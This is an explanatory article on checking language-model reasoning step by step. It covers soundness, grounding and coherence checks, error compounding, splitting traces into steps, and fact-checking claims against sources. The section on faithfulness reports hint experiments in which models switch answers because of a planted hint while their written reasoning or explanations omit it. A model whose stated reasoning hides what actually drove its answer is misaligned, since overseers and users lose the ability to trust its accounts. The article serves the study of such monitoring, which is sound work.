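# Verifying a language model's reasoning step by step against external facts and its own consistency

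## What it means to verify a model's reasoning

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. Given a hard question, current models usually write out some reasoning before or alongside the answer, which researchers call a reasoning trace or a chain of thought. Verifying this reasoning means checking not only the answer but also whether the statements the reasoning relies on are true, whether each conclusion follows from what came before, and whether any parts contradict each other.

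A trace consists of steps, each of which draws a new conclusion from premises, the statements that the step relies on. Suppose a trace reads, "The train leaves at 14:40 and takes 95 minutes, so it arrives at 16:15." The arrival time is the conclusion. The departure time and the journey time are premises given in the question, and a third premise, that an hour has 60 minutes, is unstated common knowledge. In a longer trace, the arrival time could become a premise for working out whether a passenger can catch the 16:20 bus.

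A verifier is anything that judges a reasoning step or a whole trace. It can be a person, a program such as a calculator, another language model, or the same model that wrote the trace. It judges the written argument, not whether that argument reflects the computation inside the model.

### Right answers, valid arguments and sound arguments

Logicians call an argument valid when its conclusion must be true if its premises are. They call it sound when it is valid and its premises are true. A sound argument therefore always has a true conclusion, but an unsound argument can have one too. Here are five invented replies to the question "Are whales mammals or fish?"

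| Argument | Premises true? | Conclusion follows? | Answer right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every animal with mammary glands is a mammal. Whales have mammary glands. So whales are mammals. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Every animal that lives in the sea is a mammal. Whales live in the sea. So whales are mammals. | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mammals breathe air. Whales breathe air. So whales are mammals. | Yes | No | Yes |
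| Every animal that lives in the sea is a fish. Whales live in the sea. So whales are fish. | No | Yes | No |
| Fish can swim. Whales can swim. So whales are fish. | Yes | No | No |

Someone who checked only the final answers would pass the first three replies, but only the first uses sound reasoning. The reasoning in the third would also lead to the false conclusion that lizards are mammals.

A good argument can also end in a wrong answer if the model reports something other than what it derived. *TRACE* (2026), which presents a method for scoring the arguments in traces, lists this among its failure cases, along with correct reasoning about a misread question.

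In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) measured how often right answers come with faulty reasoning. They had three frontier models solve 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard problems, and labelled each of the 237 traces for its final answer and its first false step. Of these traces, 130 had a right answer and no error, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a right answer but an error in the working. Those 24 made up about 16% of the right answers. Most of their errors had little effect. Eight occurred in a line of reasoning that the model dropped or repaired, seven concerned side remarks, and seven were calculation slips that did not affect the requested result.

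Only two of the 24 traces lacked a valid argument for their answer. In one, the question asked how many of a system's characteristic values lie below 14. The model wrongly concluded that the values above zero come in identical pairs. Two of them are distinct, at roughly 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so the model's count was still correct.

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) reports a much wider gap in a more artificial setting. The researchers trained small models from scratch on synthetic school arithmetic problems, for which a program can check every step. On problems as hard as those in training, right answers and valid traces nearly always occurred together. On the hardest problems, which went beyond the training range, 31.6% of right answers came with invalid traces. More than half of those traces had correct grammar and arithmetic, and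 failed only because a step used the wrong quantities. These models are far weaker than current commercial ones, so the percentage does not apply to commercial models. The more informative result is that a right answer was weaker evidence of good reasoning on unfamiliar problems.

Outside a test, there is often no answer key. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that outcomes can be checked automatically for much of mathematics and code, but not for many other practical tasks. For those tasks, a verifier may have to rely mainly on the reasoning. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that even when the answer is right, a wrong intermediate step can do harm if a student learns from it or a software agent acts on it.

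### Three checks

Soundness has two parts, and each needs its own check. A grounding check tests a premise against something outside the model, such as a document, a search result or a program's output. A necessity check tests whether a step's conclusion must be true if its premises are, a relation logicians call entailment.

An algebra example from You, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains*, shows the two at work. The question gives the equation x/(3x − 7) = 2/5, whose solution is x = 14. The trace goes wrong as follows:

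1. It copies the equation as x/(3x − 7) = 3/5. A grounding check against the question catches this.
2. It turns the miscopied equation into 5x = 9x − 20. The last number should be 21, and a necessity check catches the slip.
3. It concludes that x = 5. This does follow from 5x = 9x − 20, so a necessity check on this step alone finds nothing wrong.

The last line is a propagated error, meaning a correct inference from a bad premise. A verifier that checks each step in isolation will pass it.

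In principle, grounding and necessity are enough, since true premises and valid steps guarantee a true conclusion. But neither check is always conclusive. Some premises, such as rough estimates and forecasts, have no source to check them against, and much everyday reasoning falls short of strict entailment. You et al. give the example of Sarah, who puts on running shoes and stretches by the sidewalk at sunset. She is probably going for a run, but these facts don't guarantee it.

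A coherence check helps with claims that can't be checked against external facts. It tests whether statements agree with each other across steps, rewordings, related questions, samples or models. If a trace estimates that a warehouse holds 400 crates and later divides up 450, at least one figure needs correcting, even if nobody can visit the warehouse to find out which. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement because consistent statements can all be false.

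Researchers use these words in different ways. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, call the field's criteria "highly unstandardized". They use "groundedness" to mean being true to the question and any material supplied with it, and "coherence" to mean that earlier steps have supplied what a step needs. Nwadike and colleagues call a trace "valid" when its steps are correct and consistent with one another, which is a stricter standard than validity in logic.

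### What is recursive about it

"Recursive verification" refers to a family of methods, not a single standard one, in which one check uses the result of another. This can happen in three ways.

**An accepted step becomes a premise for the next.** The ARES method (You et al.) therefore judges each claim using only claims that have already passed. In the algebra example, once the verifier has rejected 5x = 9x − 20, nothing is left to support x = 5. When a claim is only probable, ARES includes it as a premise in a share of runs proportional to its score, then averages the results. ARES assumes the starting facts are true, so they need a separate grounding check. It did very well at finding propagated errors in long synthetic chains, but on PRMBench, a benchmark of errors in mathematical solutions, a language model that judged the whole chain at once did as well or better.

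**The verifier splits a doubtful part until each piece can be checked.** Take the claim "exports fell by a third after the tariff, so the tariff failed". It contains two figures to look up, a division, and a judgement about cause and purpose. Splitting the claim lets the verifier settle the figures and the division, and shows that the judgement is still open. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) studies systems that use a related idea to solve problems. In these systems, a model opens a separate context for a subproblem, works on it there, and returns only the answer. "Recursive" in the title refers to this way of dividing the work, not to verification.

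Verification includes testing the check itself. Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) did this in *APIFlow-Bench* for a program that grades software agents. Before relying on the grader for a task, they required it to reject a blank submission, accept the correct solution, and reject a version with corrupted evidence. A reviewer then tried to make the finished grader err and still found six ways to do so.

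Each of these processes could go on indefinitely, so it needs a stopping point. Working back through the premises can end at an observation or a source. Splitting the reasoning into smaller pieces can end when a piece is small enough to check by calculation or by a mechanical proof check, in which a program confirms that every line follows by fixed rules. Checking the checker often ends with a human judgement.

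These endpoints differ in strength. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) ranks eight kinds of check by how well a pass guarantees truth and how hard a pass is to fake. Proof-checking programs come first, followed by executable tests, then physical measurements and simulators, then cited sources. Human experts rank sixth and a model's own opinion last. Even a proof checker confirms only a formal statement and cannot tell whether that statement means the same as the original English. A real source may not support the conclusion drawn from it, and a person who sees only the finished output may be unable to find a fault in the code behind it.

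The last reason to stop checking is running out of money or time. A claim that no check has settled by then is unverified, which does not mean it is false. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) describes one way to ration effort: a check that takes little time or money accepts a response, rejects it, or passes it to a more demanding check such as human inspection.

### Why single steps matter

Suppose each step in a trace is right with probability p, independently of the other steps. The probability that all n steps are right is then pⁿ. Ten steps that are each 95% reliable are all right about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60), and twenty steps that are each 99% reliable are all right about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82).

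The same formula gives the length at which the chance of a flawless trace drops to some level s. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives this length as ln(s)/ln(p). The chance falls to one half after about 69 steps if each step is 99% reliable, and after about 693 if each is 99.9% reliable, so an improvement of less than one percentage point allows a trace ten times as long.

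Verification changes which error rate compounds. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, analyse a loop in which a verifier checks each new step, the model tries again after a rejection, and the whole task stops if one step fails R times in a row. Let ρ be the highest chance that the verifier rejects an attempt, and α the highest chance that a step it accepts is wrong, as long as everything before was right. The chance of completing N steps with no error is then at least

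[(1 − ρᴿ)(1 − α)]ᴺ.

In an example with 100 steps, the verifier rejects half of all attempts, the model gets 12 tries per step, and 2 in 10,000 accepted steps are wrong. The whole chain is then correct more than 95% of the time. Extra tries reduce ρᴿ, the chance that every attempt at a step is rejected, but they don't change α, the share of accepted steps that are wrong. If 1 in 100 accepted steps were wrong, no number of retries could raise this guarantee above about 37%. A system that can go back and repair earlier mistakes may do better than the formula, which assumes the worst case.

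Treating steps as independent is only an approximation, because errors tend to cluster. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports an error rate of 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after a wrong one. To test for a cause, Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running sum and planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns. The more mistakes they planted, the worse the models did on later turns, though models that reason at length before answering were largely unaffected. Accuracy also fell somewhat with length even when the record had no errors, so an error rate measured on short traces can be too low for long ones.

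Clustering also makes flawless traces more common for a given average error rate, because the errors are concentrated in fewer traces. The exact probability of a flawless trace is found by multiplying together the chance that each step is right given that all earlier steps were right. This rule holds however strongly the steps depend on each other, so the formula from Liu and colleagues, which uses it, does not need independence.

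The measured success rate for a chain of subtasks can differ greatly from the product of their separate pass rates. Wan and colleagues found that agents completed chains of 20 subtasks 33 percentage points more often than this product would suggest. The grading may explain part of the gap, since it checked only the end result and the earlier results that later work depended on.

A wrong step also does not always lead to a wrong answer. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) found that in traces from the reasoning models QwQ and R1, generally more than 80% of the erroneous steps played no part in deriving the final answer, though this share was low for some other models on competition mathematics. So pⁿ estimates the chance that every step is correct, which can be well below the chance that the final answer is correct.

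### Two related techniques

Self-consistency sampling draws several reasoning traces for one question and takes the most common final answer. It compares only the final answers, not the steps, so it can select a wrong answer over a correct one when several traces share a false premise.

Process supervision trains a model on judgements of individual steps, whereas outcome supervision uses only the final answer. The judgements can come from people or from a process reward model, a model trained to score steps.

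## Choosing the text to check and splitting it into steps

A verifier may have up to three texts to choose from. The first is the raw reasoning trace, which includes false starts, repeated checks and abandoned ideas. The second is a summary of the trace, which some providers show instead of the trace itself. The third is the explanation in the answer, which the model writes for the reader.

A summary of the trace may leave out a faulty step or add an error, so a verdict on the summary does not apply to the trace. The explanation may also omit something important that the trace contains. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) examined cases in which a hint in the prompt had changed a model's answer. In a rough keyword count across 12 models, about 87.5% of the traces mentioned the hint, but only about 28.6% of the explanations did. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero.

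### Whether the trace reflects what produced the answer

Even a raw trace may not show how the model reached its answer. Researchers call a trace faithful if it accurately reflects what led to the answer, and they often test this with hints.

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) introduced this approach. Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. Young recounts that these features changed the models' answers but that the written reasoning did not mention them.

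Anthropic's 2025 study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, inserted six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions for models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the answer, 25% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces and 39% of DeepSeek-R1's contained an acknowledgment of the hint.

Young then ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions. Each model answered every question without a hint and then with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong option. Young counted only the 10,276 cases in which the model switched to that option, and had another model judge whether the trace acknowledged the hint. The acknowledgment rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Across hint types, it was lowest for hints claiming that the model had chosen the option in an earlier conversation (35.5%) and highest for hints presented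 as stolen from the answer key (79.4%).

The rates depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, almost twice its score in the Anthropic study, perhaps because Young used more explicit hints and looser judging. Classifying the same cases by a second method raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%.

Researchers also dispute what the test measures. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might lead the model to consider option B, and the trace might then accurately record the considerations that decided the answer. A trace can also mention a hint that had no influence.

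### Deleting or altering a step

A more direct test is to delete or alter a step, let the model continue, and see whether the answer changes. If the answer changes to match the alteration, the model was using that step, at least in the edited text.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, ran this test on chains of two to six lookups among made-up facts. They replaced the result of one step with another name from the same set of facts, so they knew which final answer should follow. The small model Qwen3-4B gave that answer in 88.2% of cases. When they instead left the text unchanged and copied in the model's internal activations from a run in which the step had the other result, the model gave the predicted answer in only 76.9% of cases.

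The gap may exist because a model can reread an edited trace and follow it, even if it normally relies partly on something else. Text editing may therefore overstate how much the model depends on its written steps. The even smaller Qwen3-1.7B depended less on its written steps as the problems got longer. Its rate on the internal test fell from 68.4% with two lookups to 29.7% with six. These are small models on artificial tasks, so the percentages may not hold for other models or tasks.

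The result is harder to interpret when deleting a step changes nothing. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that intervening on single steps revealed little, because traces are repetitive and the model can recover the answer from other steps.

Cutting off the rest of the trace avoids some of this problem. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, cut each trace after every token (a word or part of a word) and made the model answer immediately. Let p(k) be the probability of the original answer after the first k tokens, and p(T) its probability after all T of them. Their score, called causal importance of reasoning (CIR), is

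CIR = (1/T) × Σ JS(p(k), p(T)), summed over k from 1 to T.

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. A score near zero means the model's answer was effectively fixed before it began to reason.

The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only the final answer. The score for its reasoning fell on 19 of them and ended below 0.1 on 18. Where the reasoning scored poorly, a second model trained to answer without reasoning did about as well, so the written reasoning had apparently contributed little to learning those puzzles.

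Other models settle on an answer partway through. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) tracked the answer's probability at the end of each step. This probability typically jumped to a stable, high level well before the trace ended, often in a single step. Stopping the trace at that point shortened it by up to 55% with almost no loss of performance. A "let me double-check" after that point may therefore have had no effect on the answer.

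A verifier would save effort if it could identify the influential steps by reading. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) tested whether this is possible in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*. They restarted a model 50 times from each point in a trace and recorded how often it reached the same final answer. They defined a step's importance as the change in that rate from just before the step to just after it. In one geometry solution, a remark about a possible error in the problem setup did not change the rate, but a similar remark about the coordinates of point A raised it from about 52% to about 94%.

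Language models that read the traces were better than a simple baseline at finding the important steps, but fell well short of the best result the data allowed. The measure also gives a score near zero to a step that the model would almost always write, even if the answer depends on it. It is therefore not safe to skip checking a step because of its wording or its low score.

### Checking the argument on its own merits

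A good reply to these worries is that an argument can be sound regardless of what led someone to write it. If a student guesses an answer and then writes a correct proof, the proof still establishes the answer. Yu and colleagues likewise distinguish whether a trace is easy to check from whether it influenced the answer. They note that a trace may have either property without the other, for example if it influenced the answer but is too vague to check.

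In Young's hint experiments, every hint pointed to a wrong option, so unless the answer key was mistaken, no sound argument for those options exists. A complete check of a trace that argues for one of them would find a false premise or an invalid step, even if the trace never mentioned the hint.

But this works only if the text contains an argument. To test for one, Yu and colleagues removed the stated answer from each trace and asked a second model to answer from the trace alone, then from the trace and the question together. They counted the trace as sufficient if the two answers matched. The test is lenient because a trace can pass with steps missing, yet scores still fell on 17 of the 40 puzzles during training. On one matrix puzzle, the traces shrank to general plans with no intermediate matrices, which left a verifier almost nothing to check.

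The researchers reduced this problem on eight of the worst puzzles by first training the model on 64 worked traces from a stronger model. The sufficiency score then reached about 0.65, compared with less than 0.1 without those traces.

The reply is also weaker when the conclusion is a matter of judgement. Suppose a model recommends one of two job applicants, citing only true facts and reasonable inferences. The argument could pass a check even if the applicant's name had decided the model's choice.

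The right text to check therefore depends on the purpose of the check. To find out whether an answer is well supported, a verifier should check the fullest argument for it, which may be the explanation or the trace without its abandoned lines of reasoning. To find out what influenced the model, the verifier also needs the raw trace, though even that may leave out some influences.

### Giving every step its premises

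Once the text is chosen, it has to be divided into steps. *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Ling, Fang and colleagues, 2023) presents a format called *Natural Program*, in which the model divides its reasoning as it writes. The model first lists the facts in the question as numbered premises, then numbers each reasoning step and cites the smallest set of earlier statements that the step needs. A verifier checks each step using only that step and the statements it cites.

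The researchers adopted this format because GPT-3.5-turbo, then the model behind ChatGPT, had judged whole chains poorly. They collected 50 valid and 50 flawed chains of reasoning for each of six datasets and asked the model whether each chain was correct. It accepted 97% of the valid chains but identified only 7% of the flawed ones. Overall it was right 52% of the time, close to chance.

With *Natural Program*, the verifier accepted 85% of the valid chains and caught 54% of the flawed ones. Much of the gain came from hiding irrelevant statements. When the verifier saw every earlier statement alongside each step, overall accuracy dropped from 69% to 57%. Without a worked example in the prompt, it fell to 53%. The method did not help on a task of joining the last letters of words, in which each step depends on all the earlier ones.

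Ling and colleagues also used the step checks to choose between answers:

1. The model writes ten chains for the question.
2. The verifier judges each step three times, and the majority verdict stands.
3. A chain survives only if all its steps pass.
4. The most common answer among the surviving chains wins. If none survive, the system can reply "unknown".

This method, called unanimity-plurality voting, slightly reduced the accuracy of the final answers compared with a simple vote over all ten chains, partly because it threw out correct answers reached through faulty reasoning. Asking for more verdicts per step caught few additional errors. On one set of arithmetic problems, going from one verdict to ten raised the share of flawed chains caught from 38% to 40%.

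### Choosing the size of a step and the context

*Natural Program* uses small steps and little context, but step size and context can be chosen separately. A verifier can check one calculation or a whole paragraph at a time, and in both cases it can be given either the necessary premises alone or everything that has passed so far. *Graph of Verification* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) allows any of these combinations. It arranges the reasoning as a graph with arrows from premises to conclusions, checks premises before the conclusions that use them, and stops at the first error.

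They first tried single calculations with minimal context, using a triangle of sums in which each row adds neighbouring numbers from the row above. Half of the triangles had one wrong digit. They scored each method with F1, here the harmonic mean of two rates: how often it passed a correct solution, and how often it found the first error in a flawed one. With two starting numbers, and so only one sum, Qwen2.5-72B scored above 98 whether it checked the text whole or in parts. With eight starting numbers, and so 28 sums, it scored 49.5 when it checked the whole triangle at once and 98.1 when it checked each sum separately.

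Ordinary prose has no obvious divisions into steps. For ProcessBench, a collection of written mathematical solutions in which people have marked the first error, the researchers checked one paragraph at a time and showed the verifier all the earlier ones. On the MATH problems, Qwen2.5-72B achieved an F1 score of 75.2 this way, compared with 60.7 when it checked whole solutions. PARC, a rival method that tries to extract only the premises each step needs, scored 66.5.

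This differs from the *Natural Program* result, where extra context hurt. One possible reason is that in *Natural Program* the model cites its premises as it writes, whereas PARC has to identify them afterwards and may miss one. GPT-3.5-turbo may also have been more easily distracted than the newer models.

Splitting can also make a model reject more correct solutions. On olympiad problems, it helped Llama-3.3-70B find the first error in 57.0% of flawed solutions, up from 30.9%, but the share of correct solutions the model passed fell from 90.0% to 64.6%. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether it is worse to miss an error or to reject a correct solution. Splitting doesn't always improve overall performance either, as the ARES results on PRMBench showed.

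### Giving each kind of step its own check

Steps also differ in kind. A program can check a multiplication, for instance, but usually not an inference about someone's motives. Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues (2026), in *VeryTrace*, therefore have a model rewrite the trace in a structured format with four types of step:

- **Compute:** the step gives a formula, and a program recalculates the result where it can.
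- **Assume:** the step relies on a fact or assumption from the problem, and a language model checks that it is consistent with the problem.
- **Deduce:** the step names its premises and a rule, such as "if A then B; A; so B". A language model judges whether the conclusion follows.
- **Conclude:** a language model checks that the final answer follows from the established claims.

A program also confirms that each step cites only earlier statements. Other checks test conditions that must hold throughout, such as a robot never entering a blocked square.

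The rewriting could hide errors, because a model that has seen a trace break one of the problem's rules might leave that rule out. *VeryTrace* therefore uses two stages. It first lists the facts, assumptions and rules from the question alone, and only then translates the trace. On a set of robot planning tasks, the success rate was 94.7% with two stages and 88.4% with both done at once. On 30 competition mathematics problems the gain was one problem, and on questions about family relationships the two-stage version did slightly worse.

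The benefit of separate types depends on the subject. Programs handled 80.7% of the computation checks on the mathematics problems but only 2.8% on the family questions, where language models did nearly all the checking. In a small test on school mathematics from ProcessBench, *VeryTrace* accepted 9.7% of flawed solutions and rejected 11.4% of correct ones. *Graph of Verification* needs less rewriting and suits loose prose, while *VeryTrace* is more useful when much of the argument is calculation.

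### How splitting goes wrong

**Splitting a claim too finely can produce pieces with little information.** *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (Lu, Ziems and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "The String is a collection of poetry". Splitting this claim further produced fragments such as "String exists", which contains almost no information about the book.

No single claim size is best for every verifier. Lu and colleagues measured a claim's size by the number of facts in it, and a verifier's confidence by the gap between the probabilities it gave to "true" and "false". With retrieved evidence, one verifier was most confident about claims with one fact, and another about claims with four. The researchers then trained a small model to keep splitting claims as long as this made the verifier more confident.

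On claims from the search service Perplexity, the trained splitter improved accuracy by an average of 12 percentage points when the original claims contained two or four facts. On claims from ChatGPT, the verifier's confidence rose but accuracy generally did not, so confidence is an unreliable guide to how finely to split a claim. When the ChatGPT claims contained four facts, the trained splitter gave lower accuracy than any of the four existing splitting methods.

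**Splitting a claim can change its meaning.** *Reasoning-CV* (Zheng and Lee, 2025) shows GPT-4o splitting the claim "Cristiano Ronaldo and his team lost in all their international matches" into pieces that include "Cristiano Ronaldo has a team", which the original assumes but does not assert. Methods that split claims accept a claim only if every piece passes, so an added piece can cause a true claim to be rejected. Across five sets of claims, the verifier MiniCheck-7B averaged 73.3% accuracy on whole claims but 65.7% after splitting. These were factual claims rather than reasoning steps, but splitting a reasoning trace can cause the same problem.

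**A step is harder to check without its context.** In one problem used by Ling and colleagues, Melanie had 10 quarters and 17 pennies, her parents gave her more pennies, and the question is how many pennies she has now. The model converted the quarters into 250 pennies and added 17, which gives a correct sum in cents, but the question was about coins. The step check missed the mistake. Ling and colleagues blame the ambiguous wording, and a verifier that sees a step without the question is even less likely to notice such a misreading.

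A step can fail verification because it omits a premise. In another example, it rained 0.81 inches in March and 0.35 inches less in April. The model correctly calculated 0.46 inches for April but cited only the second fact, so the verifier rejected the step, although only the citation needed repair. *Natural Program* does let a step use common knowledge, such as the fact that November has 30 days, without listing it.

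Adding missing premises is risky, because a convenient enough premise can make almost any bad inference valid. Labeling the added premises and checking them like any other claim is safer.

### A worked example

Here is a short invented argument:

"The hall seats 240. The box office has sold 185 tickets, and three coaches are on their way with 20 pupils each. That makes 245 people, so at least five won't get a seat."

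It can be split as follows:

| No. | Statement | Premises | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The hall seats 240. | – | Stated fact |
| 2 | The box office has sold 185 tickets. | – | Stated fact |
| 3 | Three coaches are bringing 20 pupils each. | – | Stated fact |
| 4 | The coaches are bringing 60 pupils. | 3 | Computation |
| 5 | Each ticket sold will bring one person. | – | Added assumption |
| 6 | None of the pupils is using one of those tickets. | – | Added assumption |
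| 7 | At least 245 people will come. | 2, 4, 5, 6 | Computation |
| 8 | At least five people won't get a seat. | 1, 7 | Deduction |

A program can confirm the sums in steps 4 and 7, and step 8 follows from steps 1 and 7, so a verifier reading the original paragraph might well accept it. The split version shows that the conclusion also depends on step 6, which is missing from the original paragraph. If the school bought its 60 tickets in advance, the pupils are already among the 185, and the hall has 55 seats free.

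## Checking premises against external facts

Splitting the seating argument into eight statements showed which premises its conclusion needs, but not whether those premises are true. To find out whether the box office has sold 185 tickets, a verifier needs a grounding check, which here means checking the sales record.

### From claim to verdict

A grounding check has five stages:

1. **Decide what could settle the claim.** A historical date needs a reference work, and a sum needs a calculator. Some claims are too vague or subjective for any source to settle. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) treats a claim about "the war" as uncheckable unless the claim makes clear which war it means.
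2. **Write a query.** It should name the exact person, place or period, and it should not suggest the answer.
3. **Fetch evidence.** The verifier should record where the evidence came from. In the system that *Demystifying deep search* (2025) describes, every claim carries the identifier of a stored source, and the verifier reopens that source to test the claim.
4. **Compare the claim with the evidence.** Both must concern the same thing at the same time, with the same qualifications.
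5. **Record a verdict.** The evidence supports the claim, it contradicts the claim, or the search found no evidence either way.

Suppose a teacher gives a model a museum leaflet from 2024 and asks whether a group of 30 can visit next Monday for under £200. The model writes: "There are 30 of you. The museum is open on Mondays. Group tickets are £6 each, so entry will cost £180. You can have lunch together afterwards, because the café seats 30."

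| Claim | What could settle it | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group has 30 people. | The teacher's question | The question gives this number. | Supported |
| The museum is open on Mondays. | Current opening hours | The leaflet lists Monday opening, but the museum's website now lists Monday as closed. | Contradicted |
| Group tickets cost £6 each. | Current price list | The website gives this price for groups of ten or more. | Supported |
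| Entry will cost £180. | A calculator | 30 × £6 = £180 | Supported |
| The café seats 30. | The café's seating plan | The website mentions the café but not its size. | No evidence found |

The second verdict rules out a Monday visit, even though the price is right. The last claim is still unverified, and calling the café could settle it.

### Why "no evidence found" needs its own verdict

If a source contradicts a claim, the claim probably needs correcting. If none of the sources checked mention it, the claim may still be true, and it makes sense to search others. A verifier that uses one label for both cases doesn't show whether to correct the claim or keep searching.

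In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had people check AI-written biographies against Wikipedia. They used the label "not-supported" for both kinds of failure, then examined 30 facts with that label from Perplexity, a chatbot that searches the web. Of these, 13 each contradicted a single sentence in Wikipedia. Another seven conflicted with a page as a whole, often because the page lacked something it should have mentioned if the claim were true. Three were labelling mistakes, typically because the information was on a different page. For example, one biography said a man was on a newspaper's staff, which the newspaper's page mentioned but his own did not.

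A source's silence can count as evidence if the source would be expected to cover the point. A film's absence from an actor's full list of credits is a good reason to doubt that the actor was in it, but the absence of a charity donation from the same page is much weaker evidence that the donation never happened.

More recent systems still don't separate steps that the evidence contradicts from steps that lack evidence. The step verifier in *FaithRL* (2026) can output only 1 for a supported step or 0 for anything else. The system in *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) searches the web for evidence on each checkable step and flags a factual error if the sources conflict or there are none. The researchers chose this rule to miss as few errors as possible. Together with a separate logic check, it caught about 80% of the errors people had marked, but only about 31% of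 the flagged steps were wrong. Some people who tried the system asked for it to distinguish missing evidence from contradicting evidence.

### Agreement with a document and truth about the world

In the museum example, the leaflet supports the claim about Monday opening, but the claim is now false. If the teacher had asked only for a summary of the leaflet, "supported" would have been the right verdict. A verifier's instructions therefore need to specify whether to check a claim for agreement with a particular document or for truth about the world.

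Min and colleagues check whether a source the reader trusts supports a claim, not whether the claim is universally true. This makes the check well defined, but its result can be wrong if the source is wrong. For example, a table in one Wikipedia article from their sample listed a single debut-director award for a film, but the article's text wrongly credited the film with several.

Claims in research reports need to be checked against more than the sources the reports cite. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) point out in *DeepFact* that a report's citations may be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked. Checking each claim only against its citation would miss these problems and skip claims that have no citation.

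### Fact-checking long answers

FActScore set the pattern for checking long answers. It divides an answer into atomic facts, which are short statements with one piece of information each, and calculates

score = facts that the source supports ÷ all facts in the answer.

When people did the checking, ChatGPT scored 58.3% and Perplexity 71.5% on biographies of people with Wikipedia pages. Min and colleagues also built an automatic version that estimated these scores with an error of less than 2%. Omissions don't lower the score, so a model can raise it by leaving out doubtful claims.

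A year later, Google DeepMind extended the approach from Wikipedia to the web. *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024) presents the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE), in which a language model splits an answer into facts, queries Google Search, and checks whether the results support each fact. An unrelated 2026 system for multi-hop questions is also called SAFE.

DeepMind's evaluator also clarifies vague references and discards facts that seem irrelevant to the question. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reports a criticism that this relevance filter discards many checkable claims. VeriScore, a later tool by the critics, extracts only checkable claims and uses the surrounding sentences to interpret them.

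Searching for every fact is slow, so newer tools are designed to do less of it. VeriFastScore, one of the tools that *ElementCheck* (2026) compares, uses a small trained model to extract and judge all the claims in roughly one pass, once it has the evidence. *EAVer* (2026) groups claims about the same entity and skips the search if the verifier is highly confident about every claim in the group. This saves searches, but it also means that no search is done when the verifier is highly confident and wrong about the whole group.

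Fact-checking methods designed for simple facts do poorly on research reports. Huang and colleagues tested several on 621 sentences from AI-written reports, counting both contradicted and inconclusive sentences as unsupported. With GPT-4.1 as the underlying model, DeepMind's evaluator labeled 55.9% of the sentences correctly and VeriScore 52.5%. These tools use short excerpts from search results, but the evidence for a technical claim is often spread across a whole paper. They also tend to label a sentence unsupported when a search fails. DeepMind's evaluator correctly labeled only 40.6% of the supported sentences.

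The researchers' own verifier first reads the whole report to work out what a claim means. It then searches for relevant documents, summarizes them, and asks detailed follow-up questions about each one. If it still lacks enough evidence, it searches again until it reaches its budget. With the same underlying model, it was right 83.4% of the time and cost about $1.16 per claim. Checking related claims in groups of ten reduced the cost to $0.21 per claim and the accuracy to 76.3%. The comparison may favour this verifier somewhat, because experts had already used its findings to correct the test's labels.

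Huang and colleagues gave PhD-level specialists claims to check, and hid some with known verdicts among them. Working alone, the specialists judged only 60.8% of these hidden claims correctly, even in their own fields. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% after they reviewed the verdicts and evidence from three AI verifiers in turn.

### Fact-checking reasoning traces

Reasoning traces contain plans, guesses and asides as well as factual claims. In the 13 traces that Chen and colleagues used to test their system, only 1,171 of the 2,030 sentences had anything to check.

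A model can also turn a guess into an apparent fact over the course of a trace. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 was reasoning about the New York Yankees' 1977 baseball season. It introduced a statistic with phrases such as "but I'm not sure", then treated it as settled in later steps without new evidence. A verifier should find where such a claim first appears and not count the repetitions as support.

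Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, measured how false facts in a reasoning trace relate to the final answer. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash answer each short factual question 100 times and extracted the facts it recalled while reasoning. The same model, with web search, then checked each fact separately and could abstain if a statement was too vague. When people reviewed a small sample of its definite verdicts, almost all were right.

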